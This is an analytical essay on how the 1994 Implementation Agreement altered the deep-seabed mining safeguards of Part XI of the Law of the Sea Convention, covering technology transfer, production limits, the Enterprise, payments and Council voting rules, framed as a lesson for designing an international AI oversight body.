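# The 1994 Agreement on Seabed Mining and the Design of an International AI Oversight Body

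## The deep seabed treaty and the argument drawn from it

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention), which opened for signature in December 1982, is the main treaty on what states may do at sea. It covers many subjects, including coastal waters, navigation, pollution and mining. Part XI of the Convention, with its annexes, governs mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and other industrial states refused to join, citing Part XI as their main reason. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI (the 1994 Agreement). It set aside much of the 1982 mining regime and prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict.

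The episode bears on other treaties, including any that might create an AI oversight body, a proposed international organisation with power to set, check or enforce rules on advanced AI. No such body exists today. The founders of one would want the treaty's protections to last. The protections in the seabed treaty seem not to have lasted, but whether that is so depends on the details of the history.

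### The minerals and the case for rules

A coastal state has rights over the seabed out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and further where its continental margin extends further. The Convention calls the seabed beyond those limits "the Area". Manganese nodules, which are lumps of ore, lie loose on vast stretches of it, mostly in the Pacific.

*The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) describes how the nodules became a diplomatic problem. Nandan chaired the group that negotiated the 1994 Agreement and later headed the seabed organisation, so this is a history written by participants, well documented and sympathetic to the outcome. The Challenger expedition found the first nodules in the 1870s, but it was not technically feasible to recover them until the 1960s. In 1965 John Mero published estimates of the copper, cobalt, nickel and manganese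 they contained, and many readers concluded that mining might soon pay.

Two different worries followed, one of them from the miners. Under the old doctrine of the freedom of the seas, anyone could take resources from the high seas, but nobody could own any part of the seas. A mining company needs an exclusive right to a site large enough to work without interference. A committee reporting to a White House conference in December 1965 made this point and suggested that a UN agency grant the rights.

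The other worry was that the states with the technology would take everything. President Lyndon Johnson warned in 1966 against "a race to grab and to hold the lands under the high seas". The following year Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, asked the General Assembly to declare the seabed a common heritage of mankind and to create an agency to hold it in trust for all countries. Pardo did not want the UN itself to run the scheme, because he thought the states able to mine were unlikely to accept a body in which a small country's vote counted for as much as an American or a Soviet one. His forecast held up well, as voting was one of the two issues that negotiators found hardest to settle in 1994.

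In 1968 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, reported that most people in the business thought the economic potential of seabed nodules was highly uncertain and likely to remain so for years. Companies still formed four consortia between 1974 and 1977 to pursue the nodules, with partners that included Lockheed, Royal Dutch Shell, BP and Mitsubishi. By the end of the 1980s private investment had virtually stopped.

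### The common heritage principle

In December 1970 the UN General Assembly turned Pardo's idea into a set of agreed principles when it passed the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The declaration bars any state or person from appropriating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Those who explore and exploit it must do so for the benefit of mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries, and states are to share the benefits equitably and cooperate to prevent pollution. The declaration also called for a treaty "of a universal character, generally agreed upon" to put these principles into effect. Equitable sharing and universal agreement later conflicted, because the more firmly a treaty provided for sharing, the fewer of the states able to mine were willing to sign it.

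States also interpreted the principle differently. Nandan and colleagues record that some delegations in the committee that prepared the declaration thought the principle had no legal content. After 1970 the United States maintained that mining remained a lawful use of the high seas until a new regime came into force. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing states at the UN, maintained that the declaration ruled out such unilateral mining.

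Article 136 of the Convention adopts the principle: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." The Convention does not define the phrase, but the neighbouring articles supply most of its meaning. Article 137 bars any state, company or person from appropriating the Area and vests all rights in its resources in mankind as a whole. Miners who follow the rules may still sell the minerals they recover, but Article 140 requires the financial benefits to be shared equitably.

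### The Authority

The International Seabed Authority (the Authority), based in Jamaica, manages the deep seabed. Every party to the Convention is automatically a member, and the Authority now lists 171 member states and the European Union. The United States held provisional membership until it lapsed in November 1998.

The United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, which reproduces the 1982 articles on the institution, sets up three principal organs and a separate body, the Enterprise. The Assembly, in which every member has one vote, is the supreme organ and sets general policy. The Council is the executive organ, with 36 members elected by the Assembly. It approves each plan of work, the application that then becomes a contractor's licence to explore or mine. The Secretariat, under a Secretary-General, is the permanent staff. The Enterprise is the Authority's own mining company, which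 has not yet operated independently. The most important of the Authority's expert bodies is the Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews applications before the Council decides on them.

The Authority is still writing its rules for commercial mining. Members interested in mining complained about the delay, according to *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*, an account of the Authority's July 2026 meetings by the research institute IISD.

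### The order of events

Much of the later argument turns on which treaty took effect when.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 1970 | The General Assembly adopts the Declaration of Principles |
| 10 December 1982 | The Convention opens for signature |
| July 1990 to June 1994 | The UN Secretary-General holds informal consultations on Part XI |
| 16 November 1993 | The Convention receives its sixtieth ratification or accession, which starts a twelve-month countdown |
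| 28 July 1994 | The General Assembly adopts the 1994 Agreement |
| 16 November 1994 | The Convention enters into force, and states begin to apply the 1994 Agreement provisionally |
| 28 July 1996 | The 1994 Agreement enters into force |

Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar began the consultations to bring the missing industrial states into the Convention. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, an official overview, delegates met 15 times and identified nine areas of difficulty. About thirty states took part at first. From 1992 the talks were open to all, and 75 to 90 delegations attended. The sixtieth ratification put the delegates under time pressure because the Convention would now take effect with or without the industrial states.

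The UN General Assembly adopted the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. In the preamble, states cited political and economic changes, including a turn to market-oriented approaches, and the wish for universal participation in the Convention. They also reaffirmed that the Area is the common heritage of mankind. The Agreement applied provisionally until it entered into force, so that two different mining regimes would not operate at the same time.

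### Safeguards, and what it means to reverse one

From here on, a "safeguard" is a treaty provision that limits what states or firms may do, or that guarantees others a say in decisions or a share of the benefits. A "reversal" is the removal or weakening of a safeguard. States can reverse a safeguard by amending the text, by concluding a new treaty, or by acting in ways that leave the provision without effect while its wording stays the same. Removing a provision counts as a reversal even if the provision never operated. This definition is broad, and the seabed case would not count as a reversal under a narrower one that required the provision to have operated.

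Safeguards come in three kinds. Protective safeguards aim to prevent harm. The clearest example in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* is Article 145, which obliges the Authority to adopt rules against pollution and damage to marine plants and animals. Article 146 requires similar protection for human life. Distributive safeguards share out gains. Article 140 provides for benefit-sharing, and under Article 144 states are to promote the transfer of technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries. Control safeguards determine who decides. They include the equal vote in the Assembly and the Authority's right to inspect every installation that miners use in the Area.

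Seven of the nine contested issues concerned distribution, control, or both. Four were distributive: technology transfer, limits on production, a fund to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land, and the financial terms of mining contracts. Decision-making and the Review Conference, a future meeting with power to change the system, were about control. The Enterprise involved both, since it would have given the Authority a share of the mining and a say in it. The costs of running the institution were not tied to any particular safeguard. The only protective issue was the environment, which negotiators removed from the list because they no longer thought it controversial.

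The 1994 Agreement even added a requirement that anyone who applies for a plan of work submit an assessment of its potential environmental impacts. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), in which the Authority's lawyers merged the two treaties and marked the provisions that no longer apply, leaves Article 145 intact, along with Articles 136, 137 and 140.

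Protective safeguards are not necessarily more durable than other kinds. In the early 1990s, commercial mining was not expected until the next century, so environmental rules did not yet cost companies anything. Article 145 requires the Authority to make such rules but leaves their content open, so a state that gains influence over the Council also gains influence over how strict they will be. Environmental protection could therefore weaken considerably without any amendment to Article 145.

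### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in hand, the argument from the seabed to AI runs as follows.

1. Part XI contained safeguards.
2. The 1994 Agreement weakened them.
3. This happened later, despite clauses meant to protect them.
4. Major powers and firms brought it about.
5. An AI oversight body would be in the same position.

Therefore the drafters of an AI oversight body should guard against the same thing.

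Premise 1 is safe, since Part XI contained safeguards of all three kinds. Premise 2 needs care because the 1994 Agreement weakened some safeguards but left others in place. Private firms could also already mine under the 1982 text if a state sponsored them, although people sometimes credit the Agreement with admitting them. Premise 3 needs care because Part XI had never operated when the General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement, and states began applying the two together on the day the Convention took effect.

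The protective clauses in premise 3 existed, but they applied only if the treaty was in force. Article 155 required the Review Conference to maintain the common heritage principle, and Article 161 required consensus in the Council on amendments to Part XI.

For premise 4, there is good evidence about the powers but less about firms. Nandan and colleagues note that the nine issues of 1990 broadly matched the objections that the Reagan administration had raised in 1981. The four consortia had an obvious interest in the outcome, but most of the private money had gone by the time the consultations opened. Premise 5 is a comparison, so seabed history cannot establish it without a separate look at AI.

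Whether premise 3 is true matters most to treaty drafters, because it determines what "the same thing" is. If states dismantled safeguards that were already working, the natural remedy would be entrenchment, meaning drafting that makes a provision harder to change than the rest of the treaty. If the safeguards were instead lost because of holdouts, states that stay outside a treaty or threaten to in order to change its terms, entrenchment would help much less, since an amendment clause binds only the states that have joined.

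## Rules on mining companies and benefit sharing, before and after 1994

Judging how far the 1994 Agreement weakened the safeguards in Part XI requires comparing the rules one by one. This is fairly easy because the Agreement's annex names the paragraphs of the 1982 text that "shall not apply" and gives the terms that replace them.

| Rule | 1982 text | 1994 terms | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
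| Technology transfer (Annex III, Article 5) | Contractors must license technology to the Enterprise on request, at a fair price | The Enterprise and developing states buy on the open market or form joint ventures | Distributive |
| Production ceiling (Article 151) | A formula limits nickel output for up to 25 years | No ceiling; trade rules on subsidies apply | Distributive |
| Selection among applicants (Annex III, Article 7) | The Authority chooses when applications exceed the ceiling | No selection | Distributive and control |
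| The Enterprise's first mine (Annex IV, Article 11) | Member states lend or guarantee the full cost | No duty to pay; joint ventures at first | Distributive and control |
| Payments by miners (Annex III, Article 13) | $500,000 to apply, $1 million a year, rates fixed in the treaty | $250,000 to apply for one phase, rates left to later rules | Distributive |
| Aid to land-based producers (Article 151) | Compensation or other assistance | A fund that depends on miners' payments and donations | Distributive |
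| Reserved areas (Annex III, Articles 8 and 9) | Half of each proposed site goes to the Enterprise or developing states | Kept, with new rights for the company that gave up the site | Distributive |
| Environmental assessment | A general duty on states | A duty on every applicant | Protective |

### Private companies under both texts

Article 153 of the 1982 Convention provides for a parallel system of mining by the Enterprise and, beside it, by states, state companies and private companies that a member state sponsors (United Nations, 2025). Some legal scholarship still credits the 1994 Agreement with letting private companies in. Reece Thomas (2024), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, writes that the Agreement "effectively mothballed the Enterprise and replaced it with a parallel system" of mining by sponsored private contractors. The Agreement did mothball the Enterprise, but it did not create the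 parallel system.

People at the time understood that the original regime gave private companies a role. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) quotes the Reagan administration's negotiator, who complained in February 1982 that the draft treaty discriminated against "the private side of the parallel system". *A treaty diluted* (1994), an India Environment Portal article hostile to the Agreement, also describes the original regime as leaving half the sites to private or national contractors.

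Under the parallel system, a company proposed an area large enough for two mines, split it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and handed over its survey data on both. Within 45 days the Authority chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states, and the company received a contract for the other. The Authority had little freedom to refuse. Under Annex III, Article 6, it "shall approve" any plan of work that met the requirements, unless the site overlapped with someone else's, lay in an area the Authority had closed to mining, or would give one sponsoring state too large a holding. One limit was 2 per cent of the seabed open to contractors.

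Under the 1982 text, a company with a contract still needed a production authorisation, which depended on the production ceiling, before it could sell any metal. It also had to promise to share its technology and pay $1 million a year from the start of the contract, although the Authority would waive this fee for any period in which a late authorisation held up production. The Agreement removed all of these conditions. Its new voting rules also made approval almost automatic for a qualified company, because they make it hard for the Council to reject an application that the Legal and Technical Commission has recommended. Firms that had already spent $30 million on seabed research and exploration, at least a tenth of it on the site they were applying for, could count as qualified on their sponsoring state's certification. Oxman points out that this clause covered the American consortia. The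 Agreement therefore made access cheaper and more certain for companies that the 1982 text had already admitted.

### Technology transfer

Annex III, Article 5, required every mining contract to commit the contractor to license the equipment and know-how it used in the Area to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Authority asked. The Enterprise could invoke this commitment only if it could not get equally good technology at a fair price on the open market. For any other technology not on general sale, the contractor had to obtain a written assurance that the owner would license it on the same terms. Without that assurance, the contractor could not use the technology in the Area.

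Developing states that applied to mine a reserved area had a similar claim on the company that had given up the site, unless the Enterprise had already used its own claim. Arbitrators could decide whether an offer was fair, and a contractor who broke the promise risked fines or the loss of the contract. The duty was to end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

This was a compulsory sale at a market price, used only as a last resort. Even so, it applied to suppliers who had no contract with the Authority, and the United States objected that it harmed intellectual property rights and set a bad precedent.

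The Agreement sets aside Article 5 entirely. The Enterprise and developing states are now to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot obtain it, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help, "consistent with the effective protection of intellectual property rights". Member states undertake to ensure that their contractors cooperate, but companies have no obligation to sell. Article 144, the general duty to promote technology transfer, still applies. Developing states can cite it, but they can no longer rely on a technology transfer clause in a company's contract.

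### The production ceiling

Countries that mined nickel, copper or cobalt on land wanted assurance that seabed mining would not ruin their export earnings. Article 151 gave it to them through a ceiling on seabed nickel, which would last for up to 25 years, starting five years before the first mine was due to open. The ceiling for any year *t* was:

C(t) = [N(P−1) − N(P−6)] + 0.6 × [N(t) − N(P−1)]

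N is the trend value of nickel consumption in a given year and P is the year commercial production starts. The Authority would calculate the trend from the previous 15 years of consumption. If growth was below 3 per cent a year, it would use 3 per cent, subject to a further cap. Seabed miners could therefore supply an amount equal to all the growth in the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. Land-based mines would keep the existing market and the remaining growth.

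Suppose that nickel consumption was 1 million tonnes six years before the first mine opened and grew by 3 per cent a year. The ceiling on nickel production from the seabed would be about 180,000 tonnes in the first year of mining. Article 151 reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and limited each plan of work to 46,500 tonnes a year, which would leave room for three mines of the largest size. By the fifth year the ceiling would be about 270,000 tonnes, with room for about five. Four consortia had formed in the 1970s, so on these figures the ceiling could have delayed one of them at first, but probably not for long.

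When applications exceeded the ceiling, the Authority would favour companies that gave better assurance of performance, promised earlier revenue or had already invested the most. A company that lost out would have priority in later rounds. Whenever fewer reserved areas than ordinary ones were in production, applications for reserved areas came first, so the selection rules favoured developing states as well as controlling output.

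The Agreement removes the ceiling, the production authorisations and the selection procedure. Instead, it requires mining to follow "sound commercial principles" and applies the subsidy rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the time. States may not favour seabed minerals over minerals from land, or the reverse, and a contractor that takes a forbidden subsidy breaks the fundamental terms of its contract. These rules give land-based producers some protection against subsidised competition, but none against a seabed mine that produces at lower cost. Article 150 still lists the protection of developing countries from falling mineral prices among the aims of the regime.

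The production ceiling was an economic measure, but it would also have limited the amount of seabed that companies could disturb each year. No environmental rule in the Agreement replaces that limit.

### The Enterprise and its reserved areas

Annex IV, Article 11, would have set up the Enterprise as a working mining company. Member states were to make sure it had enough money to explore and mine one site and to process and sell the metals. They would provide half as long-term interest-free loans, in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing for the other half. Each state had to hand over promissory notes for its share of the loans within 60 days of the Convention's entry into force or within 30 days of joining, whichever was later. The Enterprise could keep all of its net income for up to ten years after it started commercial production.

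A restricted *Background paper concerning the difficulties raised at the last Informal Consultation* (1991), from the early stage of the Secretary-General's talks, described the Enterprise and technology transfer as "inter-related". The Enterprise was a new company that needed capital and equipment, and the 1982 text obliged others to supply both.

The 1994 Agreement ended both obligations. No state has to finance any Enterprise mine, and the Enterprise has the same obligations as any other contractor. Its first mining must be through joint ventures. The Council is to consider letting the Enterprise operate independently when the Council approves a plan of work for commercial mining by someone else or receives a joint-venture proposal. Meanwhile, the Authority's Secretariat carries out a few of the Enterprise's functions, such as following metal markets and evaluating data on reserved areas.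 Reece Thomas notes that the Authority appointed an interim Director-General in December 2023 to oversee this work.

The Agreement kept the reserved areas but weakened the Enterprise's claim to them. Under the 1982 text, the Enterprise could take up a reserved area whenever it chose, and a developing state could apply if the Enterprise declined. The 1994 Agreement gives the company that contributed the area the right of first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply for the area within 15 years, that company may apply, provided it offers in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner. The 15 years run from when the area was reserved or when the Enterprise begins operating independently, whichever is later. Since the Enterprise has never operated independently, the period has arguably not begun for any reserved area.

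### What miners pay, and who receives it

The 1982 treaty specified mining companies' payments in unusual detail. An applicant paid $500,000 to have its application processed, then $1 million a year from the day the contract took effect. Once commercial production began, the contractor chose between two schemes. The first was a charge on the market value of the processed metals, set at 5 per cent for the first ten years and 12 per cent afterwards. The second combined a lower charge, of 2 and later 4 per cent, with a share of the contractor's net proceeds from mining. That share started at 35 per cent and reached 70 per cent on the most profitable part of the proceeds once the contractor had recovered its costs.

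The Agreement halved the application fee to $250,000 for either exploration or exploitation alone, and dropped the other payment figures. Contractors now owe an annual fee only once commercial production starts. The Council is to set the amount, and contractors may credit it against other payments. Under the 1982 tariff, a company that explored for 15 years would have paid $15.5 million before mining anything. Reece Thomas counts 31 exploration contracts in mid-2024, so the old annual fee of $1 million would now bring in $31 million a year, though some contractors would surely not have applied at that price.

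The 1994 Agreement sets only principles for royalties and profit shares. According to the United Nations overview of the consultations, delegates thought it "neither necessary nor prudent" to write new detailed rules on payments, production limits or compensation while mining was still distant. This left some of what the developing countries had lost open to later negotiation, but in a weaker position, because one of the new principles requires payment rates to be within the range that miners pay on land. Annex III still lists "optimum revenues for the Authority" as an objective, but the Agreement prevails where it conflicts with the annex. Changes to the payment system also bind existing contractors only if they agree.

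That negotiation is still going on. A report by the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2025), describes its state around 2020. Consultants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had offered several royalty and profit-based models, and in July 2019 the African Group proposed that the Authority receive at least 40 per cent of the profits. The 1982 scale ran from 35 to 70 per cent, but it applied only to the proceeds that came from mining rather than processing, which could be as little as a quarter of a company's total. The African proposal may therefore give the Authority more than the old treaty did. Umweltbundesamt found serious gaps in the MIT work, including its treatment of environmental costs, and suggested that states might need to start again.

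Article 140 still requires equitable sharing of the financial benefits, and the Authority's Finance Committee has been working on the rules since 2018, according to the International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*. There is nothing to share yet, because the Authority has not approved any contract for commercial mining (Greenpeace 2026). In the same study, *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, Harvey Mpoto Bombaka and Ben Tippet calculate that current proposals would return almost nothing to developing countries and that most of the value would go to a few companies based in richer ones. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, and states could still change the proposals. Even so, the figures show that the duty to share guarantees little while the rates remain undecided.

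Help for countries that mine the same metals on land changed in a similar way. The 1982 text required the Assembly to set up a compensation system or take other measures for developing countries that suffered serious losses, including cooperation with other international organisations. The Agreement keeps the policy of helping these countries and creates an economic assistance fund, but only contractors' payments and voluntary contributions can go into it, and the Authority must cover its own administrative costs first. A country that exports copper or nickel could therefore lose income when seabed mining starts and wait years before the fund has any money.

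### What the Agreement kept and what it added

The Agreement kept the common heritage principle, the limits on how much of the seabed one state's contractors may hold, and the requirement that contractors train people from developing countries.

The 1994 Agreement left state sponsorship unchanged, and sponsorship matters more now that nearly all activity runs through contractors. Anil (2026), in *Sea of investment*, calls it the legal gateway through which private firms enter the regime. A sponsoring state must see to it that its company follows the rules. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court for seabed mining disputes, advised that this is a duty of due diligence. The state must adopt suitable laws, do its best to enforce them, and apply the precautionary approach, but it is not automatically liable when its contractor breaks the rules.

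The strength of this safeguard depends on the sponsor. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Members of the Authority disagree about whether the "effective control" that the Convention requires means control over regulation or over the company's finances. Anil also argues that Nauru could face compensation claims larger than its national income if it tightened its rules or withdrew its sponsorship. This weakness was already in the 1982 design and does not come from the 1994 text.

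The main addition was the environmental assessment that must accompany every application. Section 1, paragraph 7, of the annex also requires the applicant to describe a programme of oceanographic and baseline studies, which record the state of the site before mining. Article 206 of the Convention already gave states a general duty to assess activities that might seriously harm the sea. The new rule makes the applicant responsible for the assessment and requires it even if no one has shown that harm is likely.

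The same section lists adopting environmental standards and researching the effects of mining among the Authority's early tasks. The Authority also kept its power to issue emergency orders against serious environmental harm. The new duty, however, is procedural: it requires a company to assess and report the possible effects of its mining, but leaves the limits on damage to the Authority's own rules.

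### Two readings of the same changes

Oxman concluded in October 1994 that the Agreement "substantially accommodates" the objections of the United States and other industrial states. He quoted each American objection alongside the new clause that addressed it. The new clauses almost fully meet the objections on production limits, technology transfer and funding for the Enterprise. The Agreement only postponed other questions, such as royalties, and there he relied partly on new voting rules and a general shift towards markets to keep later decisions moderate. Oxman was arguing for American accession, so he had reason to present the objections as met, but the clauses support his conclusion.

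The Indian article of November 1994 called the same result a dilution. It noted that the role of the Authority and the Enterprise had shrunk drastically. The Enterprise would have to raise money and technology like any other corporation, whereas in the original plan industrial countries supplied both. The article remarked sourly that the new law accepts that there are no free lunches in deep seabed mining, but its account of the rules is right. Oxman's differs very little, saying that the Agreement delayed and "sharply confined" the Enterprise and made "deep cuts" in what states and companies had to pay.

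Assessments of the 1994 Agreement differ over the purpose of Part XI. If the purpose was to keep any state from owning the deep seabed and to put mining under an international body, the Agreement preserved it. One delegate said on the day of adoption that the compromises "did not erode the fundamental concept" of common heritage (UN General Assembly, 1994). If Part XI was also meant to bring poorer countries into the industry, with a company, equipment and a predictable income, the Agreement removed most of the means. It kept the general duties to share benefits and promote technology transfer, but removed the clauses that specified what particular states and companies had to hand over.

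On the substantive rules, premise 1 holds, and premise 2 holds only for distributive safeguards. States removed the compulsory licences, the production ceiling, the funding of the Enterprise and the fixed payment rates, and they weakened the reserved areas and the aid to land-based producers. They kept every rule written to protect the marine environment and added one, so the seabed case does not show states removing protections against harm.

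## Voting and control in the Seabed Authority, before and after 1994

States left royalties, benefit sharing and the limits on environmental damage to later rules, so the strength of the surviving safeguards depends on how those rules are voted on. American officials had worried about voting in the Authority since 1982. Oxman quotes their complaints that an assembly with one vote per nation would make policy, that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council, and that its influence there would not match its economic and political interests.

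### Votes under the 1982 text

Under Article 159 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, each member state has one vote in the Assembly, which decides questions of substance by two thirds of those present and voting. The Council had to keep its more specific policies in line with the Assembly's general policies.

The Assembly would have had less freedom than this suggests. On most important matters it could act only on a Council proposal, as the UN Secretariat told delegates in a note of October 1991, reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002). It could choose a Secretary-General only from the Council's candidates, and if it disliked the Council's rules for sharing benefits, it had to send them back. It was less clear whether the Assembly needed a Council proposal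 for the budget, but it could set each member's contribution to the budget without the Council.

The Council's 36 seats were divided among five groups. Four seats went to large consumers or importers of the metals, four to the states that had invested most in seabed mining, and four to major land-based exporters of those metals. Six went to developing states with special interests, such as large populations or no coastline. The other eighteen balanced representation among regions. Each member had one vote, and the groups had no collective power.

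Article 161 set three thresholds for substantive decisions. Directives to the Enterprise and agreements with other organisations needed a two-thirds majority. Most powers over miners needed three quarters, including specific policies, inspections, the choice among competing applicants and the closing of areas where mining threatened serious environmental harm. The budget also needed three quarters. Mining regulations, benefit-sharing rules, measures to protect developing countries that mine on land, and amendments to Part XI needed consensus, which the article defines as "the absence of any formal objection".

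With all 36 members voting, 13 opponents could stop a two-thirds decision, 10 could stop a three-quarters decision, and one could stop a decision that needed consensus. The Secretariat pointed out in its note that an interest group with four seats could not block a decision without allies unless the decision needed consensus.

The German lawyer Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, expected developing countries to hold 22 to 25 seats on such a Council, Western states eight to ten, and Eastern Europe three or four. On those figures, developing countries might just have had the 24 votes needed for a two-thirds decision, but they would have fallen short of the 27 needed for a three-quarters decision. Western states could have blocked a three-quarters decision alone only if they held ten seats.

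### The Assembly loses the initiative

Section 3 of the 1994 annex reduced the Assembly's role. The Assembly now sets general policies "in collaboration with the Council". It must base its decisions on the Council's recommendations for any matter that also falls to the Council and for any administrative, budgetary or financial matter. If it disagrees with a recommendation, it returns the matter to the Council for reconsideration.

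The annex has no procedure to follow if the Council sends back the same recommendation. The Assembly can keep refusing it but cannot substitute its own decision. States had already accepted this arrangement in 1982 for the benefit-sharing rules, and in 1994 they extended it to nearly everything else, including members' contributions.

The Assembly still elects the Council, but this power is mostly formal. Each interest group nominates only as many candidates as it has seats, so Wolfrum concludes that the Assembly can only confirm the group's choice. The Assembly does draw up the lists of countries that qualify for each group, and the vague criteria leave some room for argument. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one of them.

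This division of labour still affects what the Assembly discusses. In 2024 Chile proposed that the Assembly take up the protection of marine habitats. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, China, Saudi Arabia and the African group, among others, answered that the full Assembly was the wrong place for this and that the Council should decide. Chile withdrew the draft. The African group took this position even though African states have the most weight in the Assembly, where each member has one vote.

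### Chambers, and a decision that fails with 33 votes in favour

The 1994 Agreement abolished the three-quarters threshold. Except where the Convention requires consensus, a decision of substance in the Council now needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. A chamber (unrelated to the Seabed Disputes Chamber) is a group of Council members with a shared interest. Consumers, investors and exporters each have a chamber of four members. The developing states among the other 24 members form the fourth chamber.

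Suppose all 36 members vote on a new policy, with 33 in favour and three against. The proposal has nine more votes than the 24 needed for a two-thirds majority. If the three opponents sit in different chambers, it passes. If all three are investors, it fails, because they are a majority of the four-member investor chamber. If only two investors opposed it, the chamber would be split evenly and the proposal would pass by 34 votes to two.

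Developing states need more votes to use their veto because their chamber is larger. Wolfrum cites an American estimate of eleven votes, which implies a chamber of 20 or 21 members. Developing countries that hold a seat as consumers, investors or exporters vote in those chambers instead. At least two of the four exporters must be developing states, and the investors may also include some. India, Cuba and South Korea had registered early as investors.

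The first version of the scheme, the October 1991 note, let only the consumers, investors and exporters block a decision. Its drafters thought the two-thirds rule would protect everyone else. Delegates liked the chambers but insisted that every group should have the same chance to protect its interests, and the final text gave the developing states a chamber of their own.

The 1994 Agreement did not change the list of decisions that need consensus, so any one of the Council's 36 members can still block a mining regulation or a benefit-sharing rule. The Secretariat had described this in 1991 as a risk to investors, and the negotiators reduced the risk mainly by setting a two-year deadline for finishing the regulations once a state asks for them.

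The new voting rule also changed the Council's power to halt mining in an emergency. Under the 1982 text, three quarters of the Council could order a suspension to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, but the order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. A single objecting state could therefore let mining resume. The Agreement set aside the subparagraph that contained the 30-day limit. On a plain reading, the Council can now issue such an order with 24 votes and keep it in force without consensus, unless a majority in one chamber opposes it. Three investors are enough to block an order this way.

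### A plan of work that survives 34 votes to reject it

Applications to explore or mine follow a separate procedure, which begins in the Legal and Technical Commission. A simple majority of the Commission can recommend approval. The Convention sets its membership at 15 experts, so eight are enough unless the Council has added members.

Paragraph 11(a) of section 3 then requires the Council to approve the recommended plan unless it votes to disapprove. Disapproval needs a two-thirds majority of the Council members present and voting, including a majority of those present and voting in each chamber.

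Suppose again that all 36 members vote, this time 34 to 2 to reject the plan. That easily meets the two-thirds requirement. But if both dissenters are investors, only two of the four investors have voted to reject. That is not a majority, so the rejection fails and the applicant gets its contract.

Oxman describes the vote to disapprove as the same one the Council uses for other decisions of substance, and infers that any three industrial states in a four-member chamber can prevent disapproval. Under the text, two are enough. A chamber can block an ordinary decision only if a majority of it is opposed, but disapproval needs a majority in every chamber, so a 2–2 split defeats it. Wolfrum also writes of "as few as two members".

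*Rationale for the ISA Council to Direct the ISA Legal and Technical* (2023), a briefing by the Pew Charitable Trusts, gives the same count. Pew, an American non-profit, wanted the Council to keep the procedure from applying before mining regulations exist. It also counts two abstentions as enough to save a plan, which is doubtful because in UN practice members who abstain are not "present and voting". If two investors abstained and the other two voted to reject, the chamber would have voted unanimously for rejection. Abstentions and absences do make it easier for a dissenter, though, because if only two investors voted, one of them could save the plan alone.

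A recommended plan also counts as approved if the Council takes no decision within 60 days. The Council may set a longer period, but the annex does not specify the majority it needs to do so. Members who oppose a plan therefore cannot stop it by delaying and must gather the votes to reject it.

The rule for the Council's vote on a plan depends on the Commission's recommendation. If the Commission recommends against the plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it, but only under the ordinary rule, which lets three states in one four-member chamber block it. In March 2023 the Council stressed that the Commission does not have to recommend approval or disapproval.

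The negotiators chose this arrangement so that states on the Council could not turn a qualified company away for political reasons. The Council would write objective rules, and the Commission would check each application against them. Pew quotes the drafting notes to show that the special vote assumed these rules would exist. Pew argues that without them, the Commission has to invent its own criteria, and a subordinate expert body in effect binds the organ above it.

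### Rejection was already difficult in 1982

The 1982 Convention already required a special procedure for the Council to refuse a mining company. Pew describes the special vote as something that the 1994 Agreement added, but the Secretariat remarked in a note of October 1991 that such a procedure was "already envisaged in the Convention", and Article 162(2)(j) of the 1982 text confirms this.

Under that article, a plan that the Commission had recommended counted as approved after 14 days unless a Council member submitted a specific written objection alleging that the plan broke the requirements of Annex III, Article 6. A conciliation committee would then try to settle the matter. If the objection remained, the plan still counted as approved "unless the Council disapproves it by consensus", and that consensus did not include any state that had made the application or sponsored the applicant.

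Under the 1982 rule, any single Council member other than a sponsor could save a recommended plan. Even if 35 members wanted to reject it, the company got its contract if one non-sponsoring member formally objected to the rejection. The 1994 Agreement made rejection easier in most cases. A vote of 35 to one for rejection would now defeat the plan, as would 34 to two if the two dissenters sat in different chambers.

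One important exception is that the 1982 rule excluded sponsoring states from the decision, and paragraph 11(a) does not. Suppose that two investor states jointly sponsor a company and the other 34 Council members want to refuse it. Under the 1982 rule, the 34 could have done so by consensus. Under the 1994 text, the two sponsors can vote for their own applicant and win. This could plausibly happen, because the investor chamber consists of states chosen for having invested in seabed mining, directly or through their companies.

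The 1982 Council's weak control over the approval of plans of work was also part of a bargain. Wolfrum, citing earlier work by Felipe Paolillo, notes that developing countries had accepted automatic approval only on the condition that miners would need a separate production authorisation. When the 1994 Agreement abolished that authorisation and kept approval nearly automatic, the Authority lost its main control over the number of mines, since the vote on plans of work had never given it much.

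### The Finance Committee and the American seat

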